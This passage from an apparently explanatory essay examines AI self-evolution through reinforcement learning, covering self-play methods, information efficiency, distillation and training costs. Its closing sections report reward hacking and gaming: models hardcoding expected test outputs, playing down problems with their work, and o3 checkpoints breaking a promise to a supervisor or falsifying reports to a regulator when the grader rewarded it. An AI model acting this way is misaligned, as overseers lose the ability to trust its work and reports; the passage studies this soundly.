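Larger models gained more. The average score rose by 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. Learning to write better problems contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the general model to write problems but trained it only to solve them, it scored 45.4, compared with 46.8 when it was trained to do both. Showing the model past problems mattered more, since the score fell to 43.8 without them.

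People still had a lot of influence on this practice, since they chose the problem types and reward rules and supplied the pretrained model. They also required every program to give the same output each time, which keeps checking simple but excludes programs that use randomness.

### Answers by majority vote

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed the interpreter as well. It starts with two copies of a base model: a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. Each round of training has two halves.

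1. The Challenger writes questions, and the Solver answers each one 10 times. The most common answer becomes the label, the answer that training treats as correct.
2. The Challenger trains with GRPO on a reward of 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of answers that match the label. The program subtracts a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.
3. The updated Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The program keeps those on which between 3 and 7 of the Solver's 10 answers agree with the label.
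4. The Solver trains with GRPO on these questions, earning 1 for each answer that matches the label.

The Challenger gets the full reward of 1 for a question on which 5 out of 10 answers agree, 0.4 if 8 agree, and nothing if all 10 agree. Because p measures agreement rather than accuracy, a badly worded question can split the vote as evenly as a hard one and get the same reward.

Huang and colleagues checked the labels on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, treating the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. They also tracked the average mathematics scores of three models of different sizes.

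| Round | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | Correct labels (4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 79% |
| 2 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 69% |
| 3 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 | 63% |
| 4 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 | not reported |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and every model later got worse, though none fell back to its starting level. Larger models began to decline later. The questions got harder, as intended. The Solver from round 1 answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of round 3's. The majority answer is less reliable on harder questions, so making the questions harder also made the labels less accurate. Still, the largest model kept improving while its labels fell from 79% to 63% correct, so bad labels alone may not explain the drop in round 4.

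R-Zero did surprisingly well compared with training on human data. Reinforcement learning on human-labelled mathematics problems raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score to 49.0, almost the same as R-Zero's best. Using R-Zero first and then the labelled problems raised it to 51.3. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.2 with labelled problems, 53.6 with R-Zero and 56.8 with both. Both models did best with the combination, which is evidence that self-evolution helps, but not that it can replace human data.

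One vision-language model, also trained without external data, has avoided the early decline. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that its solver was still improving in round 5, when its average accuracy reached 56.6%.

### Work without a right answer

A majority vote among a model's answers is little use for a task like writing a letter of condolence, because ten good letters will all be different. Three projects from 2026 look for ways to reward a model on open-ended tasks like this, and they differ in how much they still rely on human input.

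Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, keep the reference answer but drop the verifier. Their method, Native Reasoning Training, has the model write several chains of thought for a question and then measures how probable each one makes the reference answer. Because the method needs only an example of a good answer, it can in principle use any question that someone has answered well.

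The difficulty is how to combine the probabilities of the answer's tokens. An earlier method took their plain average. Most tokens in an answer are easy to predict, so a model could score well with almost no reasoning, and its chains of thought became short and repetitive. The most successful version of Native Reasoning Training uses

reward = Σ (−log bᵢ) × cᵢ

where cᵢ is the probability of the i-th token after the chain of thought and bᵢ is its probability without one. A token with bᵢ = 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, and one with bᵢ = 0.1 gets a weight of 2.3, about 45 times as much. The reward therefore depends mainly on the words that the model couldn't have guessed. A chain of thought that does no better than an empty one earns nothing.

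The researchers trained models on 200,000 questions with answers but no worked reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B, they report an average of 56.2 on nine benchmarks, against 46.0 for supervised fine-tuning on the same data. Plain averages of the nine published scores are 54.5 and 43.3, a similar gain. The score for grade-school mathematics rose from 29.0 to 76.0, while the score for following instructions rose only from 58.3 to 59.0. The experiment shows that the method can learn from mixed data without a verifier, but none of the nine tests measures open-ended writing, so it doesn't show that the method improves work that has no verifier. The method also needs a new answer for each question, which puts it near the bottom of the ladder of human supervision.

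Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, do without reference answers. A Proposer writes a request, such as one for career advice, and a short hint. A Generator answers the request without seeing the hint. The program then measures how much the hint would have changed the Generator's mind about its own words:

δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log p(token | request) − log p(token | request and hint)]

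A large δ means that the hint made the original answer much less likely. The Proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repeated requests. The Generator then answers each request again with the hint and trains to prefer the new answer to the old one. This training uses only the half of the pairs with the lower δ, partly because a hint with a very large effect may give the answer away. δ averaged roughly 0.05 in these pairs, so the hint made each token of the old answer about 5% less likely.

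But δ measures only how far a hint moves the model, and a misleading hint can move it as far as a good one. G-Zero's theoretical guarantee assumes that the hinted answers are nearly always better, which is what a judge would have to establish.

The gains were small. Over two rounds, the average across seven scores rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended conversation in which a language model compares answers, Llama's score rose from 24.1 to 27.9, but Qwen's fell from 8.9 to 8.5. Qwen's clearest improvement was in contest mathematics, although more than 70% of its training pairs concerned advice, writing and other miscellaneous requests.

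### A judge that learns too

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned Judge to score answers. Training rewards the Solver for high-scoring answers and the Challenger for problems on which the Solver scores badly. A fixed Judge would eventually stop distinguishing the Solver's better answers from its worse ones, so J-Zero trains the Judge as well.

Training the Judge on its own scores would only reinforce its existing judgments. Chu and colleagues instead build pairs of answers where how each answer was produced indicates which should be better. In one type of pair, the Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's, because only the Solver has practised answering. In the other, the Challenger splits the task into parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer should beat one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt. The idea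 comes from iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for training a model on the work of a person with assistants.

The Judge trains to minimise

−log σ(score of the better answer − score of the other)

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. This pushes the two scores apart in the expected direction.

The researchers tested whether that direction was right by having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair. It chose the Solver's answer over the Challenger's 87.9% of the time in the first round, falling to about 66% later as the tasks got harder. The assembled answers won only 21.1% of comparisons in the first round, so most of those pairs trained the Judge on the wrong order. They won more than half from the fourth round and later 70 to 80%, because splitting up a task helps only once the Solver can do the parts.

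Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, J-Zero improved for all ten rounds of training, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two. The table gives each method's best average.

| Method | Tasks with checkable results | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

This is the best evidence so far that a model can improve at open-ended work using its own tasks. But the fixed Judge accounts for about 80% of the gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. That Judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model trained on preferences that people and AI curated together. J-Zero adds no new human data, but it starts with a Judge that has already learned a lot about human preferences, much as R1-Zero started with a model that had already learned a lot of human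 reasoning.

The scores should also be read with some caution. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval, from 6.2 to 28.6, but a Solver trained to score well with one automatic judge may learn habits that also score well with another, such as AlpacaEval's. Creative writing improved less, from 20.8 to 30.4 on one test and from 0.9 to 2.2 on another. Ten rounds also amount to only 150 updates of the Solver, compared with 10,400 steps for R1-Zero.

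### Three ways for the loop to fail

A model can stop learning from its own problems even when every label is correct. The problems may be too easy or too hard to give any signal, or they may be of suitable difficulty but repeat something the model has already learned. Absolute Zero's Python interpreter doesn't make marking errors, but Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that the system's proposer tends to drift towards trivial programs that return their input unchanged.

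Wrong labels can reinforce themselves. Suppose that 4 of R-Zero's 10 answers share a mistake, 3 are right, and the other 3 are wrong in different ways. The mistake wins the vote, and the question passes the filter. If the Solver answers in the same proportions during training, GRPO gives each answer with the shared mistake an advantage of +1.22 and each right answer −0.82. The mistake is then more likely to win the next vote on a similar question, and by a larger margin, so the Solver can look more skilled when its answers only agree more often. Better problems wouldn't fix this. Training needs some evidence besides the answers being graded, such as a program's output or the information J-Zero uses about how an answer was produced.

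The model's output can also become less varied. Without the penalty for similar questions, R-Zero's mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 45.8, losing about half its total gain. R-Zero, G-Zero and J-Zero all measure similarity by overlapping words. This catches copied questions but can miss the same problem in a new setting, such as one about train tickets instead of apples. Chains of thought can also lose variety, as they did under the method that averaged token probabilities.

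Developers have found partial fixes for each failure, and some involve human input. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but gives the Challenger a few human examples when it writes tasks. The method then selects problems of medium difficulty from both the model's tasks and a human-made set.

### Whether a closed loop can keep going

Liu and colleagues offer a more general explanation of why these loops stall. The proposer, the solver and the verifier all draw on the knowledge in one set of weights, so rearranging it can't add information in the ordinary sense. What can grow is learnable information, the structure in the data that a model of limited size and computing power is able to pick up. The definition starts with the shortest total description of some data X:

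the smallest value of |P| + average of log(1/P(X))

Here |P| is the length of a model's description, and the other term measures how badly that model predicts the data. The model has to fit within fixed limits on parameters and computation. For the model with the smallest total, |P| is the learnable information, and the other term is noise to a learner with those limits.

Worked algebra problems contain more to learn than repeated sums or random digits, because a model that has learned algebra predicts them much better than one that hasn't. Ten thousand copies of one sum contain little to learn because a tiny model predicts them perfectly, and the same is true of ten thousand random digits because a larger model predicts them no better than a tiny one.

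A closed loop can still make progress because some tasks are easier to set or check than to solve. Running a program forwards is easy, while finding an input that produces a given output may be hard, so a model can set itself useful problems that it can't yet solve. As the solver improves, that gap closes unless the proposer and verifier improve too. Liu and colleagues give three conditions for continued progress:

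- Improvements in the solver must feed back into the proposer and verifier, so that the problems and the marking keep up.
- The model's capacity must grow, through more parameters or more computation per answer, so that it can absorb more complex material.
- The system must seek out new information, such as documents chosen to address its current failures, and turn it into new kinds of task.

They tested part of this with Absolute Zero's three problem types. To estimate learnable information, they trained a model on the generated problems and added up how much less surprising each token was after training than at first. Stronger proposers produced problems with more learnable information, and induction problems contained the most. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount fluctuated instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the problems became more uniform.

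This fits their explanation, but a single small experiment isn't enough to justify the word "only" in their title, which suggests that rising learnable information is necessary. They acknowledge that the measure is new and not widely validated, and that some learnable structure may be useless for the task.

There is also evidence that not all three conditions are necessary. J-Zero improved for ten rounds with models of fixed size and no outside documents. AlphaGo Zero improved for 40 days with a network of fixed size, a fixed number of simulations per move and no new information except the results of its own games. Both met the first condition, because their source of feedback improved along with the model. The case for seeking new information is stronger in fields that depend on facts about the world. The rules of Go determine who wins, but a model can't learn whether an untested drug damages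 the liver by questioning itself.

### Where a usable signal exists

| Field | Reward without a new human answer for each task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Games with exact rules | The result of the game | The skill may not transfer to other fields |
| Self-contained programming problems | The output of the program | Tasks can become trivial or repetitive |
| Formal proofs | A proof checker | It can't tell whether a theorem is worth proving |
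| Mathematics with short answers | A vote among the model's answers | Labels get worse as questions get harder |
| Conversation and everyday writing | A learned judge | The judge starts from human preferences |
| Medicine, law, history and most experimental science | None demonstrated in these studies | Good answers depend on experiments, records or expert judgement |

Premise 4 is well supported for the first three rows, weakly supported for the next two, and still a prediction for the last. Silver and Sutton propose learning from measured outcomes, such as crop yields or exam results. This might supply a signal in some of those fields, but none of these experiments tests it. History is harder still, because no one can rerun the events to see which explanation was right.

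Native Reasoning Training could work in more of these fields if developers keep human answers and give up only human chains of thought. That would satisfy the narrow claim's condition, and people have already written many answers to legal and medical questions. However, rewarding a model for making those answers more probable favours reasoning that leads to the experts' existing conclusions. This reward might bring the model to the level of the best reference answers in a field, but the model would need some other signal to learn where those answers are wrong.

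## How much trial and error costs compared with examples

Even in a field with a reliable verifier, learning by trial and error can take a huge amount of computation. A model may generate 10,000 tokens and receive feedback only on whether the final answer was right, whereas a worked solution provides a training target for every token. Critics therefore see self-evolution as a wasteful route to superintelligence, especially for problems that a model rarely solves.

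### How much a mark can teach

In information theory, a result carries more information the more surprising it is. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin toss carries 1 bit. If a model solves a problem with probability p, finding out whether an attempt passed or failed gives it on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail result provides the most information, 1 bit on average, when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average is only about 0.08 bits, because nearly every result is an expected failure.

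GRPO has the added problem that the model learns nothing from a group of 16 wrong answers. The table shows how both problems grow as success becomes rarer, assuming each attempt takes 10,000 tokens.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Bits per attempt | Groups of 16 with a success | Tokens written per group with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | almost all | 160,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 81% | 200,000 |
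| 1% | 0.08 | 15% | 1.1 million |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1.6% | 10 million |

Examples give much more information about hard problems than trial and error does. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, seeing that answer supplies log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. Learning whether its own guess was right supplies 0.011 bits on average, almost 900 times less. A worked solution also shows the steps.

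*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, estimates how much less information large models get per token from reward than from pretraining. In pretraining, a token carries at most about 16 bits, and Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits once a model predicts most text well. Reasoning models were writing more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so they got less than 0.0001 bits per token from reward, about 30,000 times less than from pretraining. For a software task that takes a million tokens, the gap is in the millions.

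The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument the same year. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post replying to both arguments, credits him with the point that pretraining must first raise a model's success rate to a usable level.

Ord warns that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less from either source. Developers can also raise the limit for reinforcement learning by giving partial credit. But Ord suspects that the shortage of information will make models narrower. Pretraining teaches thousands of subjects that developers never had in mind, while reinforcement learning mainly improves the tasks they choose. In DeepMind's early work on Atari video games, training a program on one game usually made another harder to learn. Since superintelligence requires breadth, a developer relying on reward might have to pay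 for practice in each field separately.

### Why a few bits can be enough

The main weakness of this arithmetic is that it counts all bits equally. Much of the information in a worked solution concerns wording, such as the choice between "therefore" and "so". A pass-or-fail result carries very little information, but all of it concerns whether the attempt succeeded.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* makes this argument but calls it speculative. It points out that reinforcement learning often improves a model greatly within hundreds or thousands of steps, and sometimes noticeably within ten. It adds that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it gives a signal at every token.

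Results in *EvoCoT* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) fit this second observation. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 40.3 on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 36.9 after fine-tuning on its own correct solutions, and 51.2 after GRPO. GRPO did better on the other three models tested, too. But GRPO also learns from failed attempts, which this kind of fine-tuning discards, so better-aimed information may not fully explain the difference.

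According to the blog post, a few bits are enough only when the model is already close to success. Reward could not realistically teach a model English from scratch. Developers therefore use "mid-training", further next-token prediction on text resembling the later tasks, to raise the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work.

This concession is a bigger problem for the broad claim than for the narrow one. R1-Zero could learn from little feedback because it had been pretrained, but a system without pretraining would have to learn everything from its own experience. That experience could include more than rewards. A robot that learns to predict what its camera will show next gets a signal from every frame, much as a language model does from every token. The arithmetic is therefore a stronger argument against learning from reward alone than against learning from experience in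 general.

### What DeepSeek's experiments cost

Trial and error can fail when a model starts too far from success. Guo and colleagues failed to improve DeepSeek's smaller models, which had 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and saw substantial gains only when they moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion. Size can't be the only factor, because Qwen2-Math-7B did improve. That model specialised in mathematics, so it probably solved enough problems at the start for reward to be useful.

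Guo and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with distillation on the 32-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-32B. They trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science, and another only to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
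| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation scored higher on every test and used far fewer solutions. The copy trained by trial and error generated 512 answers per step, for a total of more than 5 million. The distilled copy trained on about 800,000 examples, going through them two or three times.

The comparison is unfair to reinforcement learning in one respect, because it leaves out the cost of training the teacher. Guo and colleagues give that cost in hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, priced at $2 an hour.

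| Stage | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

These figures leave out pretraining and the preparatory experiments on older chips. R1-Zero's trial and error accounts for more than two-thirds of the total, while making the fine-tuning data took only about 3%. R1, which started from examples, needed 40% as much computation as R1-Zero. But R1-Zero had generated the solutions behind R1's first examples, so R1's savings in computation depended on R1-Zero's earlier trial and error.

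Further discovery may take much more computation. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that it typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a finished model use 100 times as much computation on its answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data behind this estimate is thin, that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since OpenAI's o1 and o3, and that it can enable a model to do tasks it couldn't do before with any amount of computation per answer. The 10,000-fold figure is therefore a rough description of early reasoning models and may not hold for later ones.

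### Learning from a thousand examples

Once good examples exist, a model may need very few of them. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Using a technique that makes it reason for longer, s1 scored about 57% on AIME 2024. That was 10 points higher than DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model scored after its 5 million attempts, although s1 started from a version of Qwen that had already learned to follow instructions.

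The reasoning in those 1,000 examples came from Google's Gemini, not from people. The experiment therefore shows that one model can learn another's way of reasoning from few examples, but not that 1,000 textbook solutions would work as well. Guo and colleagues say that models distilled from a strong teacher consistently did better than models trained directly on human-generated data.

### Examples that developers later withdraw

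Developers can also use examples to get reinforcement learning started. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) describes a typical case, a model with 9 billion parameters that has to interpret images and write programs to act on them. It reports that the untrained model failed in all 100 test situations, and treats fine-tuning on a stronger model's examples as essential before reinforcement learning. The failures don't quite prove that fine-tuning was essential, because a model with a 3% success rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time, and at that rate 39% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success to learn from. Still, fine-tuning was an easy way to avoid the risk of learning nothing.

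*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) puts examples in the prompt and gradually takes them away.

1. The researchers collect a small bank of solved examples for each kind of task.
2. During training, each question has some chance of appearing with two of these examples in front of it.
3. The model answers, and the program rewards only what the model itself wrote.
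4. The chance of seeing examples starts at 50% and falls steadily to zero by the end of training.

The model can't rely on examples, because some questions never come with any. The researchers' clearest test involved Q, a terse programming language used for financial databases and rarely found in public code. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data included some Q, and tested it on 136 problems.

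| Training | Valid programs | Tests passed | Problems fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| None, but with examples in the prompt | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| GRPO | 89.1% | 27.3% | 5.0% |
| GRPO with examples that fade out | 80.9% | 43.0% | 26.3% |

Neither GRPO nor the examples worked well alone. GRPO mostly taught the model to write programs that ran, even though it gave partial credit for passing some of the tests. Adding the examples made the model five times as likely to solve the whole problem, but slightly more of its programs were invalid. The 50 examples for Q contained finished code without any reasoning, so this result is compatible with the narrow claim.

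Agashe and colleagues also tried five kinds of puzzle, using examples of reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Fading examples improved GRPO's results for both models on every puzzle, by 1.3 to 22.3 percentage points. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, the examples raised accuracy at sorting words from 20% to 67% but lowered accuracy at manipulating grids of numbers from 8.7% to 1.7%. Badly matched examples can evidently do harm, which gives some support to DeepSeek's worry about restricting exploration.

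*EvoCoT* avoids outside examples by having the model write its own. The method concentrates on problems that the model has failed eight times in a row:

1. The program shows the model the question and the correct answer, and the model writes reasoning that leads from one to the other.
2. The program keeps the reasoning only if the model can reach the answer from it without being told the answer.
3. The program gives the model the question and all of this reasoning, and rewards it for finishing correctly.
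4. It then removes the last step, then the last two, and so on, until the model has to solve the problem from the question alone.

The method makes a hard problem easier by starting the model near the end. Like STaR, it needs reference answers, but not STaR's few human-written examples. The table shows two models' progress, starting from their scores after ordinary GRPO.

| Average of six mathematics benchmarks | After GRPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
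|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |

Both improved for two rounds and then got worse. Llama-3.1-8B gained less than a point at its best and ended slightly below where it started. Liu and colleagues found that the models couldn't explain some answers even after seeing them. They sometimes argued for a different answer or attached the right one to unrelated reasoning. About 10% of the problems that stayed unsolved had wrong reference answers, which more practice couldn't fix. The method helps a model that can already recognise a good solution, but it doesn't supply knowledge the model lacks.

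Developers can also reuse the results of an earlier training run. In *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model that has already been through reinforcement learning guides a new copy of the same base model. For the first 60 steps, the trained model helps write one answer in each group of 16. It replaces a token with its own only when it assigns the new model's choice a much lower probability. After that, the new model trains only on its own attempts. The paper reports consistent improvements over standard methods, but the total cost still includes the first run.

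### What open-weight developers do now

Going straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, as R1-Zero did, hasn't become the usual way to build a product. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek now trains a separate specialist model for each field, first with fine-tuning and then with GRPO. It then combines more than ten specialists into one model by on-policy distillation. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) and Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026) also describe both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

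On-policy distillation addresses the shortage of information directly. The student writes its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, but at every token it also sees the probabilities that a teacher would have given. Training reduces

Σ wᵢ × (divergence of the student from teacher i)

where wᵢ is the weight given to each teacher. DeepSeek compares the probabilities of all the possible next tokens, more than 100,000 of them, so the student gets a detailed correction at every position instead of one mark at the end. This replaced the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used for its previous model. Reward still trains the specialists, and distillation then passes on what they learned.

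Models write much of the fine-tuning data. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a large-scale pipeline for synthesising examples of agents at work. GLM-5's developers built many software environments to collect successful sequences of actions in coding and other agent tasks. The examples in *K2-Horizon* (2026) came mainly from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Three of the K2-Horizon models were fine-tuned after reinforcement learning, and much of that fine-tuning used examples that weren't checked for correctness. Two other models in the family were fine-tuned without any reinforcement learning.

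Training still relies partly on people, though. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) lists a mixture of synthetic and human-generated examples covering reasoning, mathematics, programming and tool use. DeepSeek-V4 still uses a small set of human annotations for tasks that are hard to verify. For these tasks, the model also learns to judge answers against written criteria.

The amount of fine-tuning has also grown well beyond the few thousand examples that started R1. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 660 billion tokens before four stages of reinforcement learning. R1's larger, second round of fine-tuning used about 4.3 billion tokens, or at most 13 billion counting repetition. The ZAYA1 report doesn't give details of the individual datasets.

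These recipes show what developers find economical, but not what superintelligence requires. They do make it harder to argue that examples and self-evolution are rivals, because most of the companies use both, and the examples often come from models that were themselves trained with reinforcement learning.

### Paying for discovery once

The main reply to the efficiency objection is that a discovery only has to be made once. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on the same 800,000 examples, and other developers could train on R1's outputs without repeating R1-Zero's search. A valuable enough strategy can be worth finding even by a very wasteful method.

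Patel makes a similar point about ordinary work in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). A person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. No one would train an employee who needed that much material, but developers can spread the cost of training over billions of conversations, so a model can be profitable even if it learns far less efficiently than a person.

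Patel thinks developers still need human examples. Reward can strengthen a correct solution only if the model already has some chance of producing it, so companies pay experts in each field to complete sample tasks, write marking criteria and explain their reasoning. Patel says that hundreds of experts may contribute to a single skill, and that the companies supplying this data earn billions of dollars a year. On this account, reinforcement learning still starts from human examples in much professional work, even if models write most of the examples in mathematics and programming.

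Spreading the cost also works best when the same skill is useful many times. Patel expects it to work for common office tasks and less well for jobs that regularly bring up unfamiliar problems. A superintelligence would face many such problems, and in science, more computing power often wouldn't let it make more attempts. A medical system that could run 1,000 drug trials at once, each lasting a year, would need more than 5,000 years to make as many attempts as R1-Zero did in training. Unless simulation could replace most of those trials, the system would have to learn much more from each result, and the records of earlier human research would be too valuable to leave out.

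## Is reasoning learned from reward reliable and readable?

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, including ways of getting the score without doing the task properly. Critics of self-evolution add that the resulting chains of thought can be hard to follow, so people may not notice when a model does this. Both objections affect whether anyone could safely rely on a superintelligence trained this way, but neither shows that self-evolution can't produce one.

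### Scoring well without doing the task

Suppose a programming problem asks for a function that sorts a list, and the model can see the five tests used to mark its answer. Fifteen of its 16 attempts try to sort the list but contain a bug. The other checks for the five test inputs and returns the expected outputs. It passes, so GRPO gives each of its tokens an advantage of +3.87, the highest possible in a group of 16. This attempt receives the same reward as a real solution would, and the update may make similar shortcuts more likely on other problems.

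This is called reward hacking. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, lists several things current AIs routinely do to score well, including writing the test answers into the code, training on the test set and playing down problems with their work. Models can also find shortcuts without any hint that they exist. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put models in four games with deliberate loopholes, such as a reward the model could tamper with or a task it marked itself, and the models often learned to exploit these loopholes.

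A learned reward model also has errors that training can exploit. DeepSeek found this with the reward model that scored helpfulness. In a run of about 700 steps, the helpfulness score rose while the trained model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell, so the score alone did not reveal the decline. Guo and colleagues explain that if a reward model has systematic biases, training finds answers that the reward model rates highly but people don't prefer.

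DeepSeek's preprint gives this weakness as the reason for using rule-based verifiers on reasoning tasks. Learned reward models were prone to exploitation in long training runs, and retraining them would have taken more computation and complicated the process. DeepSeek therefore used its preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training. For tasks with no reliable reward, it had human annotators create examples and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. This practice supports one of the critics' points, that examples are safer where rewards are poor.

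Rule-based rewards are harder to exploit, but they don't guarantee reliable skill. KataGo learned from the exact rules of Go and still lost to a trick that wouldn't fool an amateur. When a model grades its own answers by majority vote, as R-Zero does, the answers can agree more often while becoming less accurate.

### Learning to follow the grader

A model could learn a separate trick for each flawed task, or it could learn a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The grader is whatever scores the model's work, such as a set of tests or a reward model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this strategy reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows their intentions, which makes reward-seeking hard to detect.

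The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader.

1. A language model writes thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. They describe a grader that rewards one behaviour and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, that wants the opposite.
2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
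3. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each shows the behaviour.

The documents describe what each party wants but not how AI models respond, so a model can't copy the behaviour from them. Putting the same information in the prompt would be easier, but a model may recognise that it is being tested and do what it expects the testers to approve of.

If r is the share of answers that show the behaviour, its log-odds are log(r / (1 − r)). The measure of reward-seeking is

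gap = log-odds when the grader rewards the behaviour − log-odds when the grader rewards the opposite

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues measured the gap at four stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for ability only, with no safety training. They began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tasks, the gap grew during training whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so the later models had not just become more responsive to whatever the documents said.

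The researchers then tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the job. The last column of the table is calculated from the percentages.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
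| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it saw any documents. When the documents said that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early model did. Its honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A second task, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

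These were unfinished versions of o3, so the figures don't describe the model OpenAI released. The trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of the four tests.

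The method also identified models that other researchers had trained to cheat. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, learning to reward-hack raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The blogger vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 result in an independent course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, but found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. On this evidence, reinforcement learning can make a model seek reward, but doesn't always.

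### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Extending self-evolution to every field (premise 4) would require rewards for a huge variety of tasks, and that variety may encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

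Suppose a training run has 1,000 updates. If they all involve one kind of task, a trick specific to that task can earn reward 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each specific trick can earn reward only 10 times, while working out what the grader will check can still earn reward in all 1,000. Useful general habits, such as checking for mistakes, benefit in the same way, so making training narrower to avoid the problem would also lose the breadth developers want.

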